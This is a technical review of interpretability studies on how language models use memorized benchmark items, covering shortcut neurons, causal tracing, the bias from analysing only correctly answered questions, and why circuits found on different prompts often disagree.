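The resets hardly changed accuracy on the stable problems from the contaminated benchmarks. If the benchmarks are classified correctly, the training changed layers 18 to 20 in a way that helps with leaked problems and isn't needed for others.

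Most of the accuracy survives the reset. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the original weights came from a model already exposed to MATH-500. Restoring them can only undo what reinforcement learning added, and it removed 12 of the 20 added points. But the experiment can't show how the model gets the other 86 percent right. Yan and colleagues accept that the shortcut is partly spread over other layers.

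The evidence for singling out layers 18 to 20 is weak. Resetting them did more damage than resetting layers 21 and 22, but it also changed three layers instead of two. Per layer, the loss was 4 points against 3 on MATH-500 and 5.3 against 5 on MinervaMath. The team did not report resetting three layers elsewhere in the model. Layers 18 to 22 also did not restore the gain by themselves, since a model with trained weights only in those layers scored 46 percent on MinervaMath, below the original model's 50. The samples also look small. Every percentage in the table is even, as it would be with 50 problems per group, and in that case the 12-point drop on MATH-500 is six problems.

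The effect was stronger in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 leaked problems from 39.5 to 2.6 percent. This supports the view that these layers are important within the Qwen2.5 family, but accuracy could also have fallen to nearly zero because the mixture of old and new weights no longer worked properly.

LiveMathBench is harder than MATH-500, and the trained model solved only 21 of its 100 problems, so the group that went from wrong to right must be small. The pattern also reversed on this benchmark. Changing the layers affected the stable problems but not the supposedly leaked ones, so the layers do matter for some fresh problems. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups unrelated to memorization. If such differences can produce a gap on LiveMathBench, they can also produce one on MATH-500.

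### Turning the shortcut up and down

Yan and colleagues next picked ten individual neurons from the MLP block in each layer, favoring those that were strongly active and that promoted the tokens of the correct answer. They multiplied the activity of these neurons by a factor between 0 and 3. At layer 18, suppressing them lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. On the fresh benchmark, scaling had no consistent effect.

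Because the selection uses the correct answer, amplifying these neurons might help even if the model had memorized nothing. The lack of a pattern on fresh problems is some evidence against this possibility, although a small boost is less likely to produce a correct answer on hard problems. Layer 18 also stands out less in a sweep of all 28 layers. Scores in that sweep moved in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests it used about 40 problems, and accuracy at layers 10 and 12 varied by more than 10 points between scaling factors.

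For practical use, the team added a gate that triggers the intervention only when a probe at layer 19 scores a prompt above a threshold. The intervention halves the activity of 50 neurons. The gate triggered it on 79 of the 128 leaked MATH-500 problems and on none of the 100 LiveMathBench problems. Accuracy on the leaked problems fell from 100 to 85.16 percent, a loss of 19 problems, and accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 21 percent.

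Accuracy on LiveMathBench could not have changed, because the intervention never ran on it. The team had set the threshold so that the gate would open on only about 1 percent of control prompts. The result shows that a probe can tell many MATH-500 problems from other problems, perhaps by style or difficulty, but leaves open whether suppressing the same neurons would hurt accuracy on fresh problems. On the leaked group, accuracy started at 100 percent by construction, so any disturbance could only lower it, and the model still solved 60 of the 79 problems with the neurons suppressed. It may have recalled those 60 answers from memory stored elsewhere or worked them out.

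### Gains with nothing to recall

Random rewards can also improve a model on problems it can't have memorized, so leaked answers aren't needed to explain such gains. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* when they applied random rewards to OLMo 2 checkpoints from different stages of training and tested them on newly generated school-style arithmetic problems. One checkpoint started at 13.5 percent, and four of its eight runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent.

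A further experiment replaced every training question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. A prompt of random tokens has no stored answer, so training must have improved something more general, such as how the model lays out a solution.

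These gains are erratic. Across twelve checkpoints from the later part of OLMo 2's training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about Qwen, where the evidence of leaked problems is strong. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which explains the gains through the dynamics of training, notes that its training problems come from datasets absent from Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but the test set could still have leaked. Qwen most likely improved through both recall and better use of abilities it already had, and either could explain the change in layers 18 to 20.

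### Shortcut neurons

Researchers can be sure a model was exposed to a benchmark if they contaminate it themselves. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on general instructions mixed with half of the GSM8K test set. They trained some versions on the test problems once, others five times, and others on problems reworded by GPT-4. For comparison, they fine-tuned clean versions on the same instructions with either other math data or none.

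They scored neurons in two ways. The first score measures how differently a neuron behaves in a contaminated and a clean model. If $a(x)$ is its activation on the last token of problem $x$, and $D$ is the set of test problems, the score is

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left(a_{\text{cont}}(x) - a_{\text{clean}}(x)\right)^2}.$$

The second score measures what happens when the base model's activations replace those of a group of 512 neighboring neurons. Since a solution runs to many tokens, the replacement has to happen again at every token the model writes. With $A$ for accuracy and $A'$ for accuracy after patching,

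$$C = (A_{\text{cont}} - A'_{\text{cont}}) + 1 - (A_{\text{clean}} - A'_{\text{clean}}).$$

A group of neurons scores 1 if patching it makes no difference, higher if patching it hurts the contaminated model, and lower if patching it hurts the clean one. Patching about 5,000 top-ranked neurons, or 1.4 percent of those in Llama2-7B, was enough to bring a contaminated model down to roughly the level of a clean one. Patching 20,000 made both models worse. The table shows how patching 5,000 neurons affected Llama2-7B's accuracy on the leaked half of GSM8K.

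| Math data added in fine-tuning | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test problems, seen once | 40.5 | 27.0 |
| Leaked test problems, seen five times | 80.0 | 30.2 |
| Reworded test problems, seen five times | 46.5 | 26.8 |
| GSM8K training set | 35.0 | 28.5 |
| MATH | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| None (instructions only) | 20.2 | 21.5 |

The base model scored 18.5 percent. The most contaminated model scored 23.7 percent on a separate set of math problems, so its patched score of 30.2 is a much better guide to its ability than 80.0. This is stronger evidence than the Qwen study that a small part of a model can account for most of the benefit of leaked problems, because the team knew exactly what each model was trained on.

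The neurons' function is less clear. Patching in the base model's activations partly undoes the fine-tuning, and the selection method favors neurons for which this lowers the accuracy of contaminated models but has little effect on clean ones. Patching lowered the accuracy of the model trained on the official GSM8K training set by 6.5 points, although that model had seen no test problems. Zhu and colleagues say it had adapted to the benchmark's format. But the same training had raised accuracy on the separate math problems from 16.7 to 24.6 percent, so patching may have removed some real learning.

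Patching the neurons found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on MAWPS, another set of school math problems. In a model that had seen MAWPS problems five times, accuracy on those problems fell from 83.2 to 38.5 percent. Neurons that stored particular GSM8K answers wouldn't have this effect. The patched neurons may help the model retrieve memorized solutions in general, or they may just be where fine-tuning on math problems makes its largest changes. Testing the same contaminated models on the unseen half of GSM8K would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhu and colleagues tested only the exposed half.

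### Damage to clean scores

Zhu and colleagues found that shortcut neuron patching had mostly small side effects on other benchmarks, but *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) reports larger ones in newer models. Chai, Yu and Sakuma contaminated each model with either MMLU or TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, then applied the patching and measured accuracy on the other benchmark. Accuracy fell by 13 to 15 points in Mistral, 21 to 26 in Qwen2.5 and 6 to 19 in Llama 3.

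Patching could also push scores on leaked problems below those of a clean model. A contaminated Qwen2.5 scored 90.5 percent on MMLU questions it had seen, while a clean version scored 67.0. After patching, the contaminated model scored 41.6. A researcher without the clean version might attribute the whole 49-point drop to memorization, but contamination had added only about 23 points. The rest of the drop is damage to the mechanisms the model uses to answer questions in general.

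Chai and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they used multiple-choice questions instead of math problems, so the original technique may do better on math problems. Their own method leaves the neurons unchanged and adds a small disturbance to the numbers that represent the input text. A separate network learns to choose the disturbance so that the contaminated model's outputs match those of the base model. This lowered scores on clean benchmarks by only 1 to 4 points. In the Qwen2.5 example, it brought the score down to 78.5 percent, removing about half of the inflation.

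That may be a good tradeoff for benchmark scores, but it offers little for interpretability, because the network learns to imitate the base model's answers and can do so without restoring how the base model reached them. Similarly, a score that returns to the clean level after neuron patching doesn't show that the model has gone back to reasoning.

### Does arithmetic depend on memorization?

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) asked which other abilities depend on the weights a model uses to recite memorized text. Loss is the error that training reduces, and curvature describes how sharply it rises when the weights move in a given direction. The loss on one memorized passage curves sharply in a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage. Their curvature nearly disappears when averaged over a large body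 of text, while directions that many inputs share remain curved. The directions that are flattest on average should therefore contain much of what the model uses for recitation.

The team estimated average curvature in OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens. They split each weight matrix $W$ into simple components, each pairing an input direction $v_j$ with an output direction $u_i$. The curvature of a component is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the loss responds along $u_i$ and $\mu_j$ how strongly inputs vary along $v_j$. They kept the most curved components, a set $S$ that made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and removed the rest:

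$$W' = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} (u_i^\top W v_j)\, u_i v_j^\top.$$

They made this edit in the MLP blocks of layers 23 to 25. Different abilities kept very different shares of their original accuracy:

- reciting memorized text: 3 to 16 percent
- math: 66 to 74 percent
- recalling facts without a source: 74 to 86 percent
- answering from a supplied text: 93 to 99 percent
- logical reasoning: 95 to 106 percent

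After the edit, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.5 to 44.7 percent. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. Accuracy didn't fall on the computer science questions in MMLU-Pro.

General damage doesn't explain the pattern well. The team compared their edit with an older method that learns which individual weights to switch off to block a chosen set of memorized passages. The older method harmed the prediction of ordinary text about as much, but left GSM8K accuracy at 61.0 percent. It also suppressed less of the memorized text outside the chosen set. The model could still recite 60 percent of a collection of historical quotations, compared with 16 percent after the curvature edit. Suppressing particular passages therefore does little damage to arithmetic compared with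 removing the flat directions in bulk.

This is only indirect evidence about leaked benchmarks, and it doesn't show that OLMo 2 had memorized GSM8K. Merullo and colleagues did not compare problems the model had been exposed to with unseen ones, and arithmetic also got worse on two-digit sums that they generated themselves. They suggest that the model may have memorized common sums, or that it may calculate with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Even a general method for addition could be fragile, because a single wrong digit makes the result wrong.

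A mechanism can be general because many tasks share it, or because it works on numbers the model didn't see in training. The curvature results are evidence against arithmetic mechanisms being widely shared, but they leave open whether those mechanisms work on new numbers. Two-digit sums can't answer that question, because there are only a few thousand of them and the model has probably seen most of them in training. A researcher who finds an arithmetic circuit on GSM8K would need to test it on sums too long or unusual to have been memorized before calling it a general method of addition.

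## Do tests on correctly answered questions make a mechanism look more general than it is?

Researchers often discard the questions a model gets wrong before looking for the mechanism behind its answers. This is reasonable because many patching methods involve damaging a correct answer and then trying to restore it. But a model is more likely to be right on questions it has memorized, so this filter raises the share of memorized questions in the sample. An effect that occurs mainly on those questions will then look stronger, on average, than it is across the full set.

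Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions. The model has memorized 200 of them and gets 95 percent of those right, and it gets 40 percent of the other 800 right. Keeping only the correctly answered questions leaves 190 memorized ones and 320 others, so the memorized share rises from 20 to 37 percent. Suppose also that patching a certain layer has an effect of 0.6 on memorized questions and 0.05 on the rest. The average effect is 0.16 over all the questions and about 0.25 over the ones the model got right. If the researcher reports 0.25 as the layer's role in answering such questions, that figure will be far too high for the questions the model hasn't memorized, which make up 80 percent of the full set and 63 percent of the correctly answered ones.

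The size of the bias follows from a formula in Pan and Pan (2026), *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. If $e$ is the effect on a question, and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\bar{e}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{e}_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(e, c)}{P(c = 1)}.$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.048 and the accuracy is 0.51, which gives a bias of 0.095. The bias is zero if the effect is unrelated to whether the model answers correctly. It also approaches zero as accuracy approaches 100 percent, because the filter then removes almost no questions. The bias can also be negative. If the layer's effect were 0.05 on memorized questions and 0.6 on the others, the filter would lower the average effect from 0.49 to 0.40 and make the mechanism look less general than it is.

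Pan and Pan measured this bias in tests of whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They changed a step in an arithmetic problem and checked whether the answer changed as it should. For GLM-5.3, the success rate was 7.4 points higher on problems the model had originally answered correctly than on all 1,000 problems. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43 percent of the gap, and the rest is unexplained. The result shows that testing only correctly answered problems can matter in practice. It is evidence about memorization only by analogy, because the problems were computer-generated and the team detected no use of shortcuts.

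### Causal tracing

The best-known claim about where language models store facts comes from a sample of correct answers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researcher saves its activations.
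2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it restores:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

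In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of the lost percentage points. Meng and colleagues then restored MLP blocks and attention blocks separately, ten layers at a time, because restoring single blocks had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention blocks 1.6. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts about a subject and recall them when the model reads the end of the subject's name.

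They averaged these results over 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, taken from CounterFact, their dataset of factual statements. Their collection of 1,209 such prompts has since become a standard sample for studies of how models recall facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to study how information moves through GPT-2 XL by blocking attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, to earlier tokens. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, and blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent.

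An average probability of 27 percent is low for answers the model is supposed to have stored. A model can answer correctly without having stored the fact, but both studies treated a correct answer as recall.

### Recall, heuristics and guesses

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may know where the author was born, or it may just associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a method called PRISM to separate such cases. It distinguishes four prediction scenarios:

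- **Generic language modeling.** The model continues ordinary text, as when it follows "Nara also enjoyed success in" with "the".
- **Guesswork.** The model gives the right type of answer but isn't confident in it. GPT-2 XL suggests that Joseph Clay was originally from Ohio, when the correct answer is Philadelphia.
- **Heuristics recall.** The model relies on a surface cue, and gives Japanese citizenship to an invented person called Hirashima Hideyoshi.
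- **Exact fact recall.** The model has stored the fact, such as that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore.

Three criteria determine which of these scenarios a prediction belongs to. The first is whether the model is completing a fact. This requires that the prompt give a subject and a relation, and that the prediction be of a suitable type, such as a place. The second is confidence. A prediction counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the prompt, and as a guess if it appears there for only one.

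The third criterion is whether the answer depends on a heuristic, which Saynova and colleagues tested with three filters. The first detects overlap between the subject and the answer, as when a model gives "Lim" as the place whose capital is the invented city of Limanaga. For the second, they asked the model where the subject's name is common and checked whether it gave the same answer. For the third, they replaced the subject with a word like "he" or "it" to see whether the prompt alone suggests the answer.

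For the heuristics set, the team filled prompts with names from an online fantasy name generator and removed any that matched a real entry in Wikidata. A model can't have memorized facts about people who don't exist, so its confident answers must come from something else. For the exact recall set, they used real subjects and kept only confident, correct answers that passed all three filters. They also required each subject to score above 1,000 on a measure of Wikipedia page views, because models are more likely to have memorized facts about popular subjects. They built separate datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B because each model has memorized different facts.

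They then ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each scenario. Only exact fact recall produced a clear peak in the middle-layer MLP blocks at the subject's last token. In generic language modeling and guesswork, the most important activations were in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. In heuristics recall, no position stood out. The two Llama models gave broadly the same results.

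These results support the original claim for recall. But when the team mixed 330 exact recall prompts with 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesses, the average again showed the middle-layer peak. A researcher who saw only this average would attribute the peak to all 1,000 predictions, although two-thirds came from scenarios that don't show it on their own.

One reason is that the exact recall answers tend to have higher probabilities, so noise can remove more probability and restoring an activation can recover more. Suppose restoring an activation recovers half of the lost probability for each of two prompts. If noise lowered one answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.10, the indirect effect is 0.40. If it lowered the other's from 0.10 to 0.02, the effect is only 0.04. Saynova and colleagues therefore divided each effect by the probability lost, which weakened the peak in the mixture but did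 not remove it.

The mixture shows a problem with averaging, separate from the problem with the filter. A filter for correctness would have removed much of the mixture, because questions about invented people have no correct answers and many of the guesses were wrong. Whether averaging explains the earlier findings depends on how many of the 1,209 CounterFact items the model answered without recalling the fact.

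### What the CounterFact sample contains

Saynova and colleagues applied their heuristic filters and popularity threshold to those 1,209 items. The filters flagged 510 items as possible cases of heuristics: 335 because the prompt alone suggested the answer, 155 because the name did, and 20 for both reasons. 365 items, including some of the flagged ones, had popularity scores too low for memorization to be likely.

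| Popularity score | Possible heuristic | No heuristic found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or less | 172 | 193 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 |

The remaining 28 items have no listed score. Only 478 items, or 40 percent, look like exact recall, and some of those may be guesses. CounterFact has one prompt per fact, so the team could not test whether the model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded.

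Some items clearly don't require knowledge of the subject. The next word after "plays the sport of ice" is "hockey", whoever the person is. For 22 items, adding noise to the subject made the model's answer more likely, and the filter had flagged 18 of those because of their prompts. Across the whole sample, noise also tended to do less damage to items with that flag, which is good evidence that the filter detects a real difference between items. A few items were faulty. Meng and colleagues had let the model write part of each prompt, and eight prompts contain the word "not", so the model got credit for completing a statement that the expertise of a medical association is *not* in the field of medicine.

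But 510 probably overestimates how many answers came from heuristics. The name filter flagged at least 85 percent of the 205 items it could check. Because it uses the subject's full name, a model that knows a famous person is French might well answer "France" when asked where the name is common. The prompt filter has a similar weakness. It flags any answer that is among the model's top ten predictions when a pronoun replaces the name, but a model may know that a particular person is French even though France is a likely guess for anyone's citizenship. Saynova and colleagues describe the flags as signs that a heuristic is possible, and they do not claim that the earlier results came from mixtures.

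Their attention-blocking results are at least compatible with one. The table gives the largest percent drop in the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer for the four scenarios.

| Prompts | Attention to the subject blocked | Attention to the rest of the prompt blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, from Geva and colleagues | 60 | 35–45 |
| Exact fact recall | 80 | 15–45 |
| Guesswork | 40 | 50 |
| Heuristics recall | about 0 | 20 |
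| Generic language modeling | 7 | 50 |

The 60 percent drop that Geva and colleagues found is between the drops for exact recall and guesswork. Saynova and colleagues suggest that it averages over the two, but other combinations could produce the same number. The figure for heuristics also combines opposite effects, since blocking attention to the subject slightly lowered the probability of answers that came from the name but raised it for answers that came from the prompt.

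### How far the result can be trusted

Popularity is a weak substitute for evidence about training data. The team did not check whether any fact appeared in the models' training data, and a popular subject may have an obscure birthplace that the model never learned. The heuristic filters also miss some cases. For GPT-2 XL, they failed to flag 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects, which the model can't have memorized. For instance, it placed "Nina Schopenhauer" in philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The team dropped these predictions from the heuristics set, but similar ones about real subjects could have entered the exact recall set if they happened to be correct.

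The exact recall set for GPT-2 XL also covers only 191 facts, many of them worded several ways across its 1,322 prompts. Error bars that treat 1,000 of these prompts as independent will be too small. The Llama sets cover more facts, 580 and 601.

The probability of the predictions is a more serious confound. The main results use the highest-probability predictions in each scenario. When the team used the lowest-probability ones instead, the last token of the prompt became more important and the patterns changed. Exact recall answers generally have higher probabilities, so part of the difference between scenarios may come from probability rather than recall.

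The model probably processes the scenarios differently. A small neural network given only the tracing results identified the scenario 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But it could have learned to detect how confident the model was, or whether the names were invented or real.

PRISM covers memorized facts, not memorized test items, and its exact recall set doesn't separate items the model has seen from those it hasn't. It is direct evidence that an average can hide several ways of answering, but only evidence by analogy that memorized items could dominate an average on a contaminated benchmark in the same way.

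### Newer models

Researchers have since repeated causal tracing on newer models, still using correct answers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models on CounterFact, using a sample of 100 facts the model had completed correctly. Early MLP blocks had the largest effects in most GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention blocks also had large effects. Estimates of how much this attention matters varied by method. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, cutting off the most important attention layer reduced the restoration effect by only 8 percent, compared with 84 percent for the most important MLP layer. Blocking the output of several attention layers at once did more damage.

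*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) partly answers the confidence question. Park and Jo traced the same 1,209 facts in four models, kept the ones each model got right, and divided these into thirds by the probability of the answer. Two of the models were diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. The table shows the peak effect at the subject's last token, as a percentage of the probability lost to noise.

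| Model | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.6 | 65.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 68.9 | 77.0 |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 17.7 | 16.7 | 31.0 |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 33.6 | 34.1 | 52.6 |

In all four models, the peak was highest for the most confident answers but stayed in the same early to middle layers regardless of confidence. This counts against the idea that a few confident facts produce the whole pattern, at least in Llama and Qwen, where the peak was strong even for the least confident third. Each third could still contain answers from both heuristics and recall, because a heuristic can produce a confident answer. The filter also left each model with a different set of facts, so Park and Jo compared models only after matching answers by confidence.

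The tracing method can also create a peak. Researchers often restore about ten layers at once, which can combine many small effects into one large one. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored layers this way and found a second, later peak in layers 18 to 25 of LLaDA-8B. When the researchers restored single layers, no MLP block had an effect above about 0.03, and they concluded that the later peak was not a second place where the model retrieves facts.

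Another precaution is to choose a layer using one set of facts and test it on another. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) did this for Qwen3 and Mixtral, models that send each token through only some of their MLP units. The chosen layers had clear effects on the second set, although in Mixtral a nearby layer did slightly better. Using a second set guards against picking a layer by chance, but if both sets contain mostly memorized facts, the test can't show whether the layer matters for anything else.

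### Wrong answers from the same mechanism

Keeping the wrong answers lets researchers check whether the recall mechanism is associated with correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 factual prompts. Llama answered only 3,506 (29 percent) correctly, so a filter for correctness would have discarded most of Llama's data.

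They divided the wrong answers into two groups by how much the model's output changed when they blocked attention to the subject. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the mistake "associated", meaning it came from something the model had learned about the subject. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two often appear together in text. Llama made 1,406 associated mistakes and 7,381 others.

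Associated mistakes and correct answers depended on much the same parts of the model, while unassociated mistakes depended far less on the subject. The similarity in attention partly follows from the definition, but interventions on the subject's activations and on the last token's showed the same pattern. In Llama, popularity separated correct answers from unassociated mistakes well (AUROC 0.87), but separated correct answers from associated mistakes no better than chance (0.48). So the page-view threshold in PRISM may pick out subjects the model has learned something about, but it doesn't establish that the model has learned the particular fact.

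Filtering for correctness therefore removes some answers that use the recall mechanism, and it may keep others that don't. Cheang and colleagues put all the correct answers in one group, and classed a wrong answer as unassociated if it depended on the subject less than the correct answers did on average. Unless every correct answer depended equally on the subject, some must have fallen below that average too. Tracing those answers separately would show whether the middle-layer peak also occurs when a model gets a fact right without relying much on its subject.

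## When does a difference between two circuits show a difference in mechanism?

If a circuit found on exposed items and one found on unseen items share only 40 percent of their connections, that doesn't by itself show that the model uses a different mechanism for memorized items. Two searches on the same kind of item can disagree almost as much, because a trained model often contains many small subnetworks that can do a task, and a search algorithm returns just one of them.

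### Many circuits for one task

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input, and each had on average about 536 possible interpretations as a set of logic gates. In other small networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to about 910,000 with five. These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree, since two circuits that differ by one connection are counted separately. The number of explanations fell when a network learned several tasks at once, as language models do.

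Language models can also have more than one circuit for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time with all other connections switched off. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share.

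Circuits with low overlap can still share the connections that matter most. When the team ran this kind of search 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone gave over 90 percent accuracy. Chen and colleagues don't regard even these 11 as essential, because when they treated the two possible name orders as separate tasks, they found good circuits without the three most important ones.

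Irrelevant details also affected the result. Changing only the names in the sentences made one common search method return different circuits. Changing the order in which another method visited attention heads had the same effect. Exposed and unseen items nearly always differ in names and wording, so we should expect some difference between their circuits.

Two circuits can also differ because the researcher used different settings to find them. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits for the same GPT-2 task under thousands of combinations of published settings. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections. The circuit was mainly in early layers for 48 percent of the combinations and mainly in late layers for 44 percent. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10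 to 10,000 connections. Two combinations gave different summaries of the circuit's location and size 73 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the time when the circuits were the same size. A comparison of exposed and unseen items should therefore use the same settings for both, and preferably circuits of the same size.

### One task, rarer words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task and settings fixed and changed only how common the words in the prompt were. It used a copying task from *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025). The prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. *Illusion or Algorithm?* used random sequences because a model is unlikely to have memorized them. It found that Pythia models could copy such sequences,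 but less well when the tokens were rare.

Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pile, from about 2 to about 100 occurrences per million tokens. Each band had 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, mixed words from all four bands. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted three circuits per condition from freshly generated prompts, for a total of 75 circuits.

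Their search algorithm, ACDC, prunes the model one connection at a time:

1. Start with all the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks.
2. Replace the value that one connection carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, where new random words replace the repeated five and leave nothing to copy.
3. If the output hardly changes, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Test the next connection with all earlier removals still in place.

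If $D(C)$ is the distance between the output probabilities of the full model and those of the current circuit $C$, the algorithm removes connection $e$ when

$$D(C \setminus e) - D(C) < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If either of two connections can carry the same information, the algorithm removes whichever it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the other. When two connections are almost equally useful, small differences between prompts can decide which one survives.

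The smallest model copied poorly, with 30 to 67 percent accuracy, so the other four models provide better evidence. They scored at least 92.9 percent, and their circuits kept at least 80 percent of that accuracy while using about 3 to 12 percent of the connections. Removing a circuit left the model almost unable to copy.

The table gives overlap in percent and accuracy gains in percentage points. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. To measure the gains, the team started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one condition, and recorded how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others.

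| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5 | 76.3 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9 | 55.7 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8 | 46.5 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5 | 36.6 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Word frequency affected which connections the algorithm chose, since the gap between the two overlap columns is statistically reliable in every model. But the gap is only 1 to 3 points, and in Pythia-1.4B even two circuits for the same condition differed in more than 60 percent of their combined connections.

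The connections that looked specific to one condition also helped the others, with 81 to 97 percent of the gain carrying over. Only about 1 percent of them appeared in all three circuits for their condition, so the search probably picked most of them by chance. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance.

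### Small differences that remained

The connections still helped their own condition slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the patching method, because the advantage disappeared when they replaced values with zeros instead of values from the corrupted prompt. But zeros reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to almost nothing, so no advantage could have appeared in them. With average values, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points but was not statistically significant, so a small real difference between conditions remains possible.

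Whole circuits also transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7 percent on the two rarer bands, while the rarer bands' own circuits scored 79.9 and 85.9 percent. Circuits from the rarer bands scored 92.1 percent on the more common words, slightly better than those words' own circuits. If rare and common words used separate mechanisms, accuracy should have dropped in both directions. Size is a more likely explanation, because the rare-word circuits had about a fifth more connections and included most of the connections in the common-word circuits.

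In another test, the team copied activations between prompts from different bands. The output followed the copied activation as reliably as it did when both prompts came from the same band. This is only limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the copying worked best in late layers, where the answer is largely determined. The result mainly shows that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, though it could still compute the answer differently for each.

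The models did settle on rare words later than on common ones, at 78 to 90 percent of the way through their layers compared with 61 to 72 percent. This matters for the LogitTrace detector, which flags a math problem as contaminated if the model settles on an answer early, because timing can differ even when the circuits seem to do the same thing.

### Keeping connections or whole components

Researchers can test a circuit by keeping only the connections the algorithm selected, or by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. Most studies take the second approach, which lets much more information through.

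Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on the connections common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, these connections scored about 12 percent on their own and about 97 percent when the team kept whole components, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the inflation was 22 points.

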